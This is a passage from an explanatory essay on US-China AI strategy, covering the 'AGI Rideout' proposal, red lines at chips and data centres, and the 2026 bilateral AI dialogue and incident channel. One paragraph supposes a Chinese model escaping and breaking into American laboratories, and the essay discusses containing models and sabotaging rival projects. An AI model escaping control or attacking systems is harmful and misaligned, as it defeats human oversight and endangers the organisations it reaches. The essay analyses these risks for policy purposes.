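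The "AGI Rideout" strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller proposed in April 2026, puts less weight on winning the race. They want the United States to avoid strategic disaster however AI develops, and to keep as many options open as possible. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing, AI-enabled weapons. Neither measure requires China's consent, which is an advantage over a mutual promise.

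Rideout would do little to reduce the danger of an uncontrolled system, because it isn't a plan to slow AI down. A country whose rival has better AI may also be unable to counter unknown weapons. The strategy looks strongest if Fearon is right that disarming a nuclear power would be hard even with very advanced AI, because the trailing country could then safely wait.

### Red lines at chips and data centres

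Abecassis would keep deterrence but apply it much earlier. A good red line is one that a state must cross before it can commit the forbidden act, and that others can monitor. An intelligence recursion is hard to monitor. It also leaves very little time to respond, because the same AI that writes ordinary software might soon be doing autonomous research. Abecassis therefore suggests drawing red lines at producing advanced chips, or at gathering enough chips in data centres to train a frontier model.

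These are much easier to observe and would give a rival far longer to object. Hendrycks and Khoja partly agree, saying that if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, transparency measures could help states commit to earlier red lines with wider margins.

Abecassis acknowledges that this would delay some other benefits of advanced AI. The aim would change from steering AI development away from its most dangerous form to preventing advanced AI altogether. Companies have already built very large data centres, so a strict limit might also require governments to dismantle some of them.

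A limit on computing would also need regular revision. If, hypothetically, better algorithms cut the number of chips needed for the same result by two-thirds each year, a limit of 100 units would have to fall to 11 after two years to have the same effect. DeepSeek's success with relatively little infrastructure shows why a fixed limit might not last.

Earlier red lines would also make hacking less useful. A half-built data centre has few computers to attack. A chip factory has many, but damage there would also affect phone makers and other customers. A state enforcing these red lines would probably rely more on trade restrictions or physical force.

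### What governments had done by late 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). He wanted the two leading AI powers to become more transparent. China's commerce ministry said the latest round of trade consultations had included the first dialogue on AI under that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

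President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week produced a formal agreement. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, whose next exchange is due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The name therefore doesn't show that the two governments were negotiating about superintelligence as Hendrycks and colleagues define it.

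In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover human oversight and the testing of advanced models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the talks involve no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

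Bessent described the channel as a way for each side to warn the other promptly about its own models. If a Chinese model escaped and began breaking into American laboratories, an early warning from Beijing might persuade Washington that it wasn't facing a deliberate attack. The channel would help less when a laboratory suspected sabotage. In the earlier crisis example, a fault raised the estimated probability of sabotage to 67%. If a guilty rival would deny responsibility 95% of the time and an innocent one always would, a denial would lower that probability only to 66%.

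The published wording of the agreement on AI doesn't mention sabotage, attacks on data centres or limits on hardening. Neither government appears to have publicly endorsed or renounced sabotaging AI projects. So the common knowledge that Hendrycks and colleagues consider essential to MAIM is missing, as are Mazarr's promises of restraint. Abecassis asked in April 2025 why states weren't already threatening each other's AI projects, apart from restricting exports, and the public record still contains no clear answer.

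OpenAI and Anthropic have been tightening their security, mainly to contain their models and prevent theft. If they continue, American projects will become harder to hack whether or not the US government wants this.
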